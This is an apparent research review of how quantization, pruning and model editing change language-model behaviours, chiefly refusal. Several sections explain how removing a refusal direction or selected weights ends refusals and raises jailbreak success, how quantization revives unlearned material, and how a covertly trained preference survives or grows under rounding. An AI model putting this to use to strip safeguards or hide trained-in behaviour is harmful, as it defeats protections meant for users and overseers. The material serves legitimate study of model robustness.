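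The weights that mattered most to refusal also mattered to other abilities. Removing them from the 7-billion-weight model ended its refusals, but also cut its average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests from 58% to about 35%. That is no better than guessing, which would average about 37.5% because three of the tests have two options per question and three have four.

Wei and colleagues then removed only weights that ranked high for refusal but not for ordinary instructions. With less than 3% of the weights removed, nearly all attacks succeeded and accuracy stayed above 50%. They describe the effect on usefulness as mild, but when scores are corrected for guessing, a model with 50% accuracy has kept only about 60% of its original score. They also identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, so some attacks counted as successful may have produced useless text.

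Random removal was much less selective than targeted removal. Removing 10% of the weights at random reduced accuracy to below 50% and also noticeably weakened refusal. This difference is the study's best evidence that some weights matter more for refusal than for other tasks.

Two further results are evidence against a simple store of refusals. More than half of the model's attention heads carried enough information to tell harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy, yet removing the most accurate heads was a less selective way to break refusal. Information about harm is evidently available in many places that don't control the response to it. When Wei and colleagues froze the weights they had identified, ordinary further training could still erode refusal. After training on 100 harmless examples, attack success was 94% with nothing frozen and 89% with two thirds of the weights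 frozen. The model could apparently learn to bypass the old mechanism without changing it.

### Several directions with a common core

Later researchers still found refusal easy to control, but they no longer attributed it to a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found cone-shaped regions of activation space in which every direction affects refusal. They also found directions that work independently of one another. Independence is a stricter condition than being at right angles, because a change along one direction in an early layer can alter activations along another in a later layer.

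*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, impossible requests and requests too vague to answer. Their directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In Gemma-2-9B, removing any one of these directions reversed at most 14% of refusals across all the kinds, while removing a direction estimated from a mixture of them reversed 81%. The kinds of refusal therefore share a large component. Strengthening any of the directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more of everything, and the choice of direction mostly changed the wording. Strengthening randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

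Recognizing harm and declining to help also seem to be separate steps. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and that a model could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak had suppressed its refusal. A damaged model that complies with a harmful request may therefore have lost either step.

Training may affect how concentrated refusal is within a model. In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou compared 11 models and placed them on a spectrum from concentrated to distributed refusal. They concluded that a model's position depends on its post-training, not its architecture. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) found that refusal was harder to remove by abliteration when developers had included several kinds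 of safety signal in the pretraining data.

### Easy to remove, hard to hit by chance

If one direction has so much influence over refusal, random noise might seem likely to destroy it. Geometry suggests otherwise. In Llama-2-7B, the list of numbers that represents each token has 4,096 entries, so it can change in 4,096 independent directions. Suppose that noise changes the list by a total length L and favours no direction. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of its components along those 4,096 directions add up to L², so each averages L²/4,096. The typical component along any one direction is the square root of that:

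typical change along one direction = L / √4,096 = L / 64

Typically, only about 1.6% of the noise's length lies along the refusal direction. A component at least four times that size, or one-sixteenth of the length, occurs in about one draw in 16,000.

Suppose a model refuses when its activation along the refusal direction is above 8, and a harmful request produces 12. A change aimed directly against that direction needs a length of just over 4 to reverse the decision. Random noise would need a length of about 256 before its typical component along the direction reached 4, and it would push towards refusal as often as away from it. Noise might ruin the model's ability to write long before it was strong enough to remove the refusal. If a request produced only 8.5, the refusal would be far easier to reverse, which fits the evidence that decisions made by a small margin fail first.

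This is why easy removal on purpose doesn't imply fragility under noise. But the calculation rests on assumptions that real damage can break:

- The noise favours no direction. Gaussian noise of equal strength on every weight satisfies this where it leaves a single matrix, but later layers amplify some directions and shrink others. Rounding errors depend on the weights and needn't satisfy it at all.
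- The damage affects only the final signal. In a real model it can also disrupt the earlier layers that recognize a harmful request, in which case the signal never forms.
- Each prompt gets fresh noise. Damaged weights stay the same for every prompt, so one unlucky set of errors can push many prompts the same way. That would help explain why Kaya's noisy copies differed from one another even though their average effect on refusal was close to zero.

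Xu and colleagues describe a clear violation of the first assumption. They rounded a model's stored activations, not its weights, and found that the harm depended on whether the entries that encode refusal were also the unusually large ones. Unusually large entries make the rounding coarser for every value that shares their scale, so small entries that encode refusal can round to zero.

The calculation also doesn't show whether refusal is more robust than other abilities, because any single direction is equally protected from random noise. For a skill that uses 100 directions, √(100/4,096), or about 16%, of the noise's length would fall within those directions, but whether that matters depends on how precise the values along them must be for the skill to work.

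### What compression does to the direction

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) re-estimated the refusal direction after compressing two Llama chat models. In every compressed copy, a single direction could still switch refusal on or off. The table compares each copy's direction with the original and gives attack success on plainly worded harmful requests where they reported it. They calibrated Wanda on either general instructions or examples of refusals.

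| Model and compression | Similarity to original direction | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 1 | 16% |
| 8 bits | 0.996 | – |
| AWQ | 0.996 | – |
| Wanda, half removed, general text | 0.539 | 17% |
| Wanda, half removed, refusals | 0.351 | 17% |
| Magnitude pruning, half removed | 0.337 | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 1 | 1% |
| 8 bits | 0.990 | – |
| AWQ | 0.994 | – |
| Wanda, half removed, general text | 0.902 | 4% |
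| Wanda, half removed, refusals | 0.732 | 1% |

Chhabra and Khalili found that quantization left the refusal direction almost unchanged while pruning displaced it, and they conclude that this is why quantized models are safer than pruned ones. Their results make this explanation doubtful. In Llama 2, magnitude pruning and refusal-calibrated Wanda moved the direction by nearly the same amount, yet attacks succeeded 60% of the time on one pruned model and 17% on the other.

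Part of the displacement may also come from the way they measured it. They chose the most effective direction separately in each copy, from all layers and several token positions. In four of the five pruned copies, the chosen direction came from a different layer or position than in the original model. Directions from different layers can differ a good deal even in an undamaged model. In the one pruned copy where the layer and position stayed the same, the similarity was 0.902.

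Chhabra and Khalili also tried strengthening the original direction in one layer of the pruned models. Attack success on plain requests fell by 17–41% in relative terms, with little effect on ordinary tests. In the magnitude-pruned model it fell from 60% to about 48%, still far above the 16% measured before pruning. Because the repair was deliberately small, the result doesn't show how much of the loss came from the displaced direction.

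Data from a larger set of quantized copies are stronger evidence against the explanation. Kadadekar found similarities above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ copy he checked, including copies that had lost 12 to 68 points of refusal. He detected no relationship between the similarity and his measure of how much the wording of refusals had drifted.

A model can stop refusing even when its refusal direction is preserved, because cosine similarity ignores strength. In the invented example, compression could lower the harmful request's value from 12 to 7 without turning the direction. The similarity would be 1, and the model would comply. Compression could also raise the value at which the model refuses. A better test would measure how far harmful requests move along the direction as well as where it points, although Kaya found that even such movements didn't reliably predict behaviour.

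Kadadekar also examined individual neurons. He labelled the 5% in each layer that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts as safety-associated. These neurons took on 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others, but the excess appeared in both safe and unsafe copies, so it couldn't be used to identify which copies would lose refusals.

Some copies may still recognize danger but no longer act on it. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check. They count the danger-related words that the model's activations make likely before it starts its reply, then compare dangerous prompts with harmless ones that only sound alarming. In six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, the effects on this internal signal varied with the level of rounding. Running the test on Kadadekar's worst copies could show whether they fail to recognize danger or recognize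 it without acting on it.

### Thirty components no more important than others

Elluru and colleagues' study of a vision-language model provides the clearest evidence against refusals being stored in one place. The model has 81 components: an attention block and an MLP block in each of 40 layers, and a projector that passes image information to the language model. The researchers ran the model on a harmful input, replaced one component's activation with its activation from a matching harmless input, and measured how much the model's preference for refusing changed. They called the 30 components with the largest effects safety-critical, then used the pruning method Wanda to remove half the weights from chosen sets of components.

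| Components half-pruned | Refused | Incoherent | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| Projector only | 35.8% | 1.0% | 63.2% |
| The 30 safety-critical ones | 32.5% | 2.1% | 65.4% |
| 30 chosen at random, average of ten trials | 32.6% | 2.2% | 65.2% |
| The 51 others | 27.7% | 12.6% | 59.7% |

Damaging the supposedly critical components affected refusal no more than damaging random ones. The projector had the largest effect of any component in the first test, but pruning it alone caused a drop of only about three points.

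The experiment is a weaker test than it appears. Wanda pruning keeps the weights that contribute most, so each critical component may have kept working with half its weights. A random set of 30 of the 81 components would also include about 11 of the 30 critical ones. A fairer test would remove components completely and draw the random sets only from the 51 non-critical ones.

The result is still compatible with Arditi and colleagues' finding, because refusal can be concentrated in one direction in the activations while the weights that produce it are spread across the model. Attention and MLP blocks throughout the model add to the same residual stream, so many of them can push activations along that direction. Suppressing the direction everywhere cancels all their contributions, but if only some blocks are damaged, the others still produce the signal.

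### How an edit changes one fact

Knowledge editing has a much smaller target. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They scrambled the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", so the model no longer answered "Seattle", then restored one internal state at a time. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, was especially effective at bringing the answer back.

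Their editing method, ROME, treats the second matrix of an MLP block as a lookup table. The matrix W receives a key k, which represents the subject, and returns a value that carries facts about it. To make the model answer "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower, the method finds a value v that produces the new answer, then changes the matrix:

new W = W + (v − Wk) × u

Here u is a row of numbers with u·k = 1, so the new matrix returns v for the key k. For any other key q, the output changes by (v − Wk) multiplied by u·q. The method uses statistics from ordinary text to choose u so that u·q is usually small. MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2023), spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

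A successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored in the edited matrix. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the restoration test barely predicted which layer would be best to edit. Edits often worked well in layers where the test had found little sign of the fact. The edit may override an answer that the model still computes elsewhere.

### What fails as edits accumulate

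Small overlaps between an unrelated key and many edits add up. If the key overlaps each edit by 0.02, one edit disturbs its output by 2% of the edit's size. After 1,000 edits of equal size in unrelated directions, the total disturbance is about √1,000 × 0.02, or 63% of the size of one edit. If the edits push in similar directions, the total is much larger.

Several studies in 2024 found serious damage of this kind. Gu, Xu and colleagues, in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested four editing methods on three models and eight types of task. Edits that corrected facts also harmed reasoning, question answering and other abilities. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, added facts one after another with ROME and MEMIT. The model slowly lost earlier edits and some task skill, then abruptly lost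 nearly everything.

Yang, Sun and colleagues reported in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* that a single ROME edit could make a model collapse, and that a jump in perplexity revealed the collapse. Their follow-up, *The Fall of ROME*, traced the worst cases largely to an inconsistency in how the software calculated u. It used slightly different versions of the key in two parts of the formula, so it sometimes divided by a number close to zero and made an enormous change to the matrix. Those collapses are evidence of a fault in the method and show very little about how models store facts.

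Newer methods limit the damage. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) restricts each change to directions that a large sample of existing knowledge hardly uses, so u·q is close to zero for those keys. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) found that repeated edits made the edited matrix grow out of proportion to the rest of the model. Limiting that growth and stopping each edit earlier allowed 10,000 sequential edits without losing performance on other tasks.

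It is less certain whether the edits themselves work. Many tests gave the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer while checking the next one. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), average success fell from a reported 96.8% to 38.5% when models had to write whole answers unaided. Methods that added facts one after another failed badly by 1,000 edits.

### Editing and compression compared

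Compression removes abilities in a fairly regular order, with rare facts, exact formats and long calculations among the early losses. Editing seems to damage abilities in a less regular order. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* that most editing methods preserved general abilities for only a few dozen edits and then harmed different abilities to a roughly similar extent. Larger models and instruction-tuned models were harmed less. The edits also weakened safety, even in models with safety training, although they did not target refusal.

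The difference may come from where the damage occurs. Rounding and pruning usually affect every layer a little, while ROME puts all its changes into one matrix and MEMIT into a few. Once those changes are large enough, every token passes through a badly distorted layer, and easy tasks suffer along with hard ones. Wang and Bagci's results also suggest that location matters, since removing a run of neighbouring layers disrupted the usual order in which behaviours are lost.

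The comparison is loose, because the editing studies did not correct scores for guessing or match the overall loss to that of a compressed model. An abrupt collapse also leaves few intermediate stages in which to see the order in which behaviours break. A fairer experiment would stop the edits while the model still had, say, 80% of its above-chance score, then compare it with a pruned copy that had lost the same amount.

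## What does uneven fragility reveal about how behaviours are implemented?

Uneven fragility mostly reflects how narrowly a model's usual response outscores the next best one. It is weaker evidence that two behaviours rely on separate mechanisms. Narrow margins explain much of the order in which short answers fail, but they don't explain why one model's 4-bit copy refuses less than the original and another's refuses more. Other explanations are that rounding erases the small weight changes from post-training, that a behaviour depends on a few vulnerable components, or that a damaged model still computes the right response but doesn't produce it.

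### When one behaviour fails before another

Neuropsychologists face the same problem with brain injuries. If a patient can no longer name animals but still recognizes faces, naming may use a separate mechanism from face recognition, or it may be the harder task. Only a second patient with the reverse pattern rules out difficulty as the sole explanation. Together, the two cases form a double dissociation.

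In Wang and Bagci's formula, a task with fragility n keeps exp(−n × h) of its score at damage strength h, so the more fragile of two tasks always loses a larger share of its score. If another kind of damage reverses that order, a single scale of damage can't fully explain the losses. Across all kinds of damage, the formula left about a quarter of the variation unexplained. Chance accounts for some of that, and mechanisms that some kinds of damage affect more than others could account for some too.

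A reversal can also appear without separate mechanisms. Suppose refusal and maths always decline by the same amount, but each measured score has a random error of about 4 points. Among 50 damaged copies, the two most extreme will seem to show opposite patterns, with one losing about 13 points more refusal than maths and the other about 13 points more maths than refusal. If a study reports only those two copies, random error will look like a double dissociation.

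Two scores can also reflect the same setting. For example, one copy may wrongly answer harmful requests while another wrongly refuses harmless ones. Shifting a single refusal threshold in opposite directions in the two copies would produce both errors.

### Refusal and task skill

Removing the refusal direction stops most refusals and leaves exam scores almost unchanged. One heavily pruned Llama model in the UniComp study showed the opposite pattern, keeping 96% of its safety score but only 31% of its reasoning score. These results don't establish a double dissociation, in which refusal and skill can each be damaged while the other is spared, because they come from different models and different tests.

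Kaya's copies of Qwen2.5-3B allow a better comparison, because they all come from the same original model and were tested with the same prompts and judge. The table compares each copy's loss in predicting the original's harmless replies with its change in compliance in the forced-start test.

| 4-bit copy | Loss in log-probability per token | Change in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 0.080 | +4.8 points |
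| Plain rounding | 0.144 | +6.2 points |
| MXFP4 | 0.265 | −0.7 points |

MXFP4 harmed text prediction most and refusal least, so refusal is not simply more fragile than text prediction. However, Kaya measured how well the model predicted the original's replies and ran no task benchmark, so the comparison doesn't show how problem solving changed. Plain rounding also lowered refusal of harmless requests by 6.4 points, though this could be chance. If the drop is real, the rounded model may have become more compliant in general without getting worse at recognizing harm.

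Refusal and task skill therefore seem to be partly separate, though both require the model to understand the request.

### How margins set the order

An answer survives damage as long as its margin is larger than the disturbance. Wang and Bagci write this as:

m + σ × ξ > 0

Here m is the answer margin, σ is the size of the disturbance at a given dose, and ξ is a random number that can be positive or negative. The chance of survival depends only on the ratio m/σ, so doubling the margin has the same effect as halving the disturbance.

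In the fragility formula, halving the disturbance changes h and leaves n alone, so it divides the negative logarithm of every task's score by the same factor. Doubling a task's margin must then divide its fragility by that factor too, whatever the margin was to begin with. Only a power law behaves like this:

n is proportional to 1 / m^β

If the strength h grows with the square of the disturbance, β is 2, and halving the margin makes a task four times as fragile. At a dose where the task with the wider margin keeps 90% of its score, the task with half that margin keeps 0.9⁴, or 66%. Across the eight models, the median estimate of β was 1.95, but the estimates ranged from 0.74 to 3.07.

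A value near 2 supports the theory less than it seems to, because Gaussian noise gives roughly the same value. The table covers only the case of one rival answer and doesn't account for guessing.

| Margin ÷ disturbance | Answers that survive | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.369 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.173 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.023 |

The last column falls by a factor of 2.1 over the first doubling and 7.5 over the second, so this isn't an exact power law. Over both doublings it falls sixteenfold, which corresponds to an exponent of 2.

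Comparing models gives better support for the role of margins. The orders in which different models lost tasks had a median correlation of 0.946. When Wang and Bagci removed the part of each order that margins could predict, the correlation fell to 0.678. Removing the part that the undamaged model's accuracy could predict lowered it only to 0.921. Models seem to lose abilities in a similar order partly because they have similar margins on the same tasks.

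### Margins beyond exam questions

*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) found the same pattern in two language models that fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. With weights and activations both at 4 bits, choices with a margin below 0.1 changed 47% of the time in one model and 51% in the other. A disturbance with no preferred direction should change such near ties about half the time. A bell curve with a single fitted width matched the rate of changes across all margins to within an average of 0.1 percentage points in one model and 0.8 in the other.

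*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested reward models, which score replies for use in training. In all 30 combinations of model and quantizer, at least 89% of the preferences that quantization reversed had an original gap between the two replies' scores of less than twice the typical disturbance. Hua and colleagues' social bias tests and Razan and Shivam's work on weakly held refusals fit the same pattern.

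*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* argues that, during long reasoning, rounding can make an uncertain model write "Wait" or "But" and start a new line of reasoning when it should have continued the current one.

### Where margins fall short

Margins predict much less about individual facts than about whole tasks. When a model wrote out capitals and science answers, the margin before compression correlated only weakly (0.09 to 0.13) with whether an answer survived. Wang and Bagci measured each margin against a short list of wrong answers, but a model that writes freely can make many other mistakes. Consistent with this, margins predicted the survival of science answers much better when the model chose from a list (0.55 to 0.66) than when it wrote them (0.04 to 0.27).

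The disturbance also isn't always simple noise. *The Vulnerability Window* applied its noise model to language models that act as judges by comparing two replies in writing. The noise model predicted that 23.6% of one 4-bit judge's verdicts would change, but 37.6% did, including many with margins three to five times the typical disturbance. Kaya also cites a study of 16 models by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), which found that quantization shrinks margins instead of adding random noise to them.

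Margins can identify which refusal decisions are at risk, but not whether the overall refusal rate will rise or fall. In Kaya's experiment, real rounding errors pushed many decisions in the same direction, while random errors of equal size had an average effect near zero.

*Technical Report 146*, a follow-up to Kadadekar's study of compressed copies, tested whether a copy's uncertainty about its first token predicted lost safety, and found no relationship (a correlation of 0.08). AWQ raised this uncertainty and GPTQ lowered it, yet both produced copies that lost refusals while their text quality held. This is weak evidence against the margin explanation, because the report covers only 11 compressed copies and measures general uncertainty. That uncertainty can be high even when a model is almost certain to refuse, for example if it is equally likely to begin with "I" or "Sorry".

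### Does rounding erase post-training?

Post-training changes most weights only slightly, so rounding the weights might undo it. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.10, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.21 to 0.23 becomes 0.20 with or without the change. *DAQ* (2026) argues that behaviour from post-training is fragile for this reason, and the explanation would fit Rath and Maliakkal's claim that compressed models fall back on stereotypes from pretraining.

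Quantization can undo much of the effect of machine unlearning, which trains a model to stop reproducing chosen material. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods on news articles and the Harry Potter novels. With methods that also protected general performance, models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget before quantization, and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

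Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. Unlearning typically uses a learning rate of 0.00001 or less, compared with a peak of 0.0003 in the original training of Llama 3 8B, and penalizes changes to other answers. Most weights in the original and unlearned models therefore round to the same values.

In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) compared the weights of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model before and after unlearning. Unlearning changed the average weight by only 0.00003 and left 83% of the weights exactly as they were. The 4-bit levels were about 0.268 apart, and more than 99.9% of the weights still rounded to the same level. They conclude that the updates were too small to cross the boundaries between levels.

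Rounding can enlarge a small change if the weight is already close to the boundary between two levels. When weights are rounded to the nearest 0.10, a change from 0.24 to 0.26 moves the rounded weight from 0.20 to 0.30, five times the original change. If weights are spread evenly between levels, a change of 0.02 moves one weight in five across a boundary. Those weights change by 0.10 and the others don't change, so the average change is still 0.02.

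By the same arithmetic, the unlearning update would move about one weight in 9,000 across a rounding boundary. The overlap would be 99.99%, but about 750,000 weights would still change by a full step, so a high overlap alone does not show that rounding erased the update.

### How much of an update a model needs

Two older methods suggest that a fine-tuned model can do without most of the detail in its update. DARE, introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu et al., 2023), randomly drops a share of the weight changes and enlarges the rest to keep the average the same. Dropping 80% of the changes and multiplying the rest by five is the same arithmetic as in the rounding example. DARE could drop 90% of the changes, and sometimes 99%, with little effect on the abilities that fine-tuning had added.

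BitDelta, a method from a 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues, keeps only the sign of each change that fine-tuning made to the weights, plus one shared size for each matrix. This stores the changes at one bit per weight, and the fine-tuned models still performed nearly as well as before.

Neither method adds error to the pretrained weights, so they don't show that fine-tuned behaviour is safe under ordinary compression. They do suggest when erasing the fine-tuning changes should matter. In Mishra and Mehreen's model, rounding was equivalent to dropping 99.99% of the changes, well beyond DARE's limit. Their rounding step was unusually coarse because they set it for a whole matrix or the whole model. With groups of 64 weights and a typical weight of 0.02, the step would be about 0.007, and about one change in 250 would cross a rounding boundary, which is still slightly beyond DARE's limit. Ordinary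 fine-tuning makes larger changes, so more of them should survive.

Even for unlearning, the erasure of small weight changes may not be the whole explanation. An unlearned model might still store the material and give other answers only slightly higher probability, so any disturbance could bring it back. Mishra and Mehreen train the model until its outputs on the forgotten material differ from the original model's by a set margin, and they report that the forgetting then survives 4-bit rounding. They intended this to force larger weight changes, but it also widens the gap in probability between answers, so its success fits both explanations.

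### A preference that rounding strengthened

A more direct test measures how much of an update survives rounding and whether the behaviour survives with it. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, gave Qwen2.5-7B a preference for pandas in two ways. They trained some copies on lists of numbers written by another copy that had been told to love pandas. The lists never mentioned pandas, but the preference carried over, an effect called subliminal learning. They trained other copies on text that openly praised pandas, stopping when the preference was about as strong.

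They then rounded the models with two 4-bit formats, HQQ and NF4, whose errors differed in size by no more than 4%. The table shows the probability the models gave to "panda" when asked for their favourite animal. The controls were trained on number lists from a copy with no such instruction.

| Version | Trained on number lists | Trained on open praise | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 53–56% | 51% | 17% |
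| HQQ, 4 bits | 61–67% | 50–52% | 17% |
| NF4, 4 bits | 28–30% | 51–53% | 18% |

Quantizing the model with HQQ strengthened the hidden preference, while NF4 nearly removed it. Both formats preserved more than 99% of the fine-tuning change, measured along its original direction in the weights, so the loss under NF4 can't be explained by that change being erased. When Masud and Shefa shuffled HQQ's errors within each group of weights, the preference ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original strength, after subtracting the controls.

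Boundary crossings may help explain how an update can survive while its effect changes. In the earlier example, the average change is still 0.02, but each weight moves by either 0 or 0.10. These movements typically differ from the intended change by 0.04, twice its size. The differences depend on which weights lay near a boundary, so they vary from one format to another.

The results for the openly trained models also fit poorly with the idea that small updates are more fragile. These models reached the target strength within 20 training steps, while the models with the hidden preference made three full passes through 7,500 examples. The openly trained models' weights therefore probably changed less, but their preference was much more stable. The results cover one preference in one model, with two training runs of each kind, so nobody knows yet whether refusals behave more like the hidden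 preference or the open one.

If rounding undid post-training, over-refusal should fall, because pretrained models rarely refuse. Abbas and colleagues found that it rose in some 4-bit models and fell in others.

### Behaviours that depend on a few components

A behaviour that relies on a few components should survive most damage but fail suddenly when the damage reaches them, while one spread across many components should decline more gradually. Refusal partly fits the first pattern, because one direction in the activations controls much of it. Qi and colleagues (2025), cited by Kaya, also found that refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply.

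Xu and colleagues rounded stored activations to 4 bits. When a model then complied with a prompt it had originally refused, they found the first token at which the new reply differed from the refusal. In Qwen-2.5-7B, all 465 such replies differed at the first token. In Mistral-7B, only 8% of 50 replies did, while 74% first differed between the second and tenth tokens. They conclude that refusal is concentrated in Qwen and distributed in Mistral.

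A simpler explanation is that the same rounding evidently disturbed Qwen far more, since it lost more than nine times as many refusals. A badly disturbed model will often change its first word regardless of where its refusals come from. A fairer comparison would adjust the rounding until both models had lost the same number of refusals.

Evidence from damaging weights gives less support to the idea that refusal is fragile because it is concentrated. Elluru and colleagues found that pruning the components that seemed critical to refusal harmed it no more than pruning random ones. Concentration in the activations may still make refusal sensitive to a particular rounding error, because many small errors across the weights can add up along one direction.

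### Answers that get lost on the way out

A damaged model may contain the right information and still give the wrong response. Models' answers about truth and bit-width can differ from the information inside them, but this doesn't show that damage causes the mismatch, because it occurs in undamaged models too.

In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied facts that models got wrong because of damage. They quantized four models of 7 to 9 billion weights with GPTQ and asked them to complete sentences such as "The capital of [country] is". To follow each answer through the model, they applied the model's final output step to the residual stream after every layer, which shows the word the model would produce if it stopped there.

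In the 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer still emerged in the middle and later layers, but more weakly than in the original model, and another word became more probable by the final layer. The right answer usually remained among the five most probable words. Copying the original model's activations into the early layers, at the last token of the subject, restored much of the right answer's probability, so the later layers could evidently still use undamaged input.

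Zhou and colleagues then tried to repair the 4-bit models without training. They kept the first two layers of Llama and Mistral at 8 bits, and protected the weights in Qwen and Gemma that seemed most vulnerable. They also amplified the output of the layer where the model was most confident.

| Model | Facts recovered by protecting weights | With amplification too |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 75% |
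| Mistral-7B | 67% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34% | 64% |

These percentages overstate the repair. Zhou and colleagues tested only facts that the original got right and the 4-bit copy got wrong, so the copy's score started at zero and could only rise. Many of those facts probably had narrow margins, and a second 4-bit copy with different errors would have recovered some of them by luck. A fair control would measure how many facts such a copy recovers.

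The weakened signal also looks much like a narrow margin. The model chooses a wrong answer because its signal is slightly stronger than the right answer's, and strengthening the right answer's signal reverses the result. Failed output and narrow margins may therefore describe the same failure, at least for facts when weights are stored at 4 bits.

### When the computation itself collapses

The 2-bit models failed differently. The right answer didn't emerge at any layer, and its final rank fell into the thousands. Restoring the original activations for the subject didn't help, because the damaged layers couldn't process them.

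Zhou and colleagues traced this to the parts that retrieve facts. In many models, each MLP neuron has a gate that lets a signal through or suppresses it, depending largely on whether the gate's input is positive or negative. At 2 bits, more than 30% of these inputs had the wrong sign. Of the neurons that ranked in the top 1% by activity in either the original or the damaged model, only about a tenth did so in both. Attention also spread over too many tokens and settled on the wrong ones.

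Zhou and colleagues took facts that Llama got right at both 16 and 4 bits, then rounded only its first layer to 2 bits. Accuracy on those facts fell from 100% to 65%. It fell to 42% with the first two layers at 2 bits and to 3% with the first six, even though the remaining layers were intact. None of the repairs that had helped at 4 bits worked.

This collapse is a poor guide to how an undamaged model organizes its behaviours, because once the early layers stop working, everything that depends on them fails together. The bit count doesn't determine when this happens. Alimaskina and colleagues' 32-billion-weight model still solved 93% of GSM8K problems at 2 bits, so its basic computations must have survived.

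### Features that blur before the text gets worse

Damage can also change a model's internal features without obviously affecting its output. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, measured this with sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that translate a model's activations into thousands of features, most of them inactive at any moment. Many features respond to something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a grammatical form.

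Duan ran the original and rounded models on the same text and counted a feature as surviving if its activity in the two models correlated above 0.9. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B with plain rounding.

| Bits | Change in perplexity | Features that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 28% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12% |

At 6 bits, perplexity had barely changed, but about half the features had fallen below the threshold. All of these still had a correlation of at least 0.5 with the original, so rounding had changed them without destroying them. Duan didn't test what the features do, so whether this change matters is unknown. The undamaged model's perplexity was 459, or 46 with more context, both very high for a model of this size, so the apparent improvement at 7 bits may be an artifact of the test.

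Duan made a more informative comparison by pruning enough small weights to raise perplexity about as much as 6-bit rounding had. Of the Gemma features that failed under at least one method, 79% failed under both, compared with about 37% expected if the two sets were unrelated. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, the overlap was 86%. In Gemma, 92% of the features in the top quarter by peak signal survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. Different kinds of damage therefore seem to threaten the same weak signals, much as they threaten the same answers with narrow margins.

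Duan found that rarely active features were no more fragile than others after accounting for signal strength. This seems to conflict with the early loss of rare facts, but a rarely active feature can have a strong signal when it is active, while the answer to a rare factual question may have a weak one.

### Longer training and lower tolerance

If training packs more information into the same number of weights, each weight may need to be more precise. Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, compared more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training). Quantization harmed models more when they had trained on more text, and it harmed smaller models more than larger ones. Armstrong (2026), in *When Flat Minima Fail*, found that the harm from 4-bit rounding in a 160-million-weight model kept growing after the full-precision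 model had stopped improving.

The amount of training text may not be the cause. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so the models that have trained longest have also spent the most time at low rates. In *Training dynamics impact post-training*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) examined models with up to 32 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. They found that quantization error diverged from ordinary loss once the learning rate fell, largely regardless of how much text the model had been trained on.

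None of these studies compared behaviours, so they can't show that longer training makes refusal or reasoning especially fragile. They do suggest that the amount of damage at which older models failed may not predict when newer models with different training will fail. They also give us less reason to think that behaviours break early simply because a model learned them last, since the way training ends can change how much rounding the weights harms the whole model.

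### Matching explanations to behaviours

No single explanation fits every behaviour, and some of the pairings below rest on much better evidence than others.

| Behaviour | Explanation that fits best | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual and reasoning answers | Narrow margins | Which individual facts survive |
| Long reasoning | Narrow margins at uncertain steps, then collapse under heavy damage | Why some models stop correcting themselves |
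| Exact formats | Narrow margins, in part | Why double answers fail before JSON |
| Refusal | Narrow margins, plus errors that push many decisions the same way | Which compressed copies will shift, and in which direction |
| Answers on bias tests | Narrow margins | The extra stereotypes in open-ended writing |
| Unlearned material | Erased updates, narrow margins or both | How much each contributes |

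Truthfulness and a model's grasp of its own situation are missing from the table because the evidence doesn't favour any one explanation.
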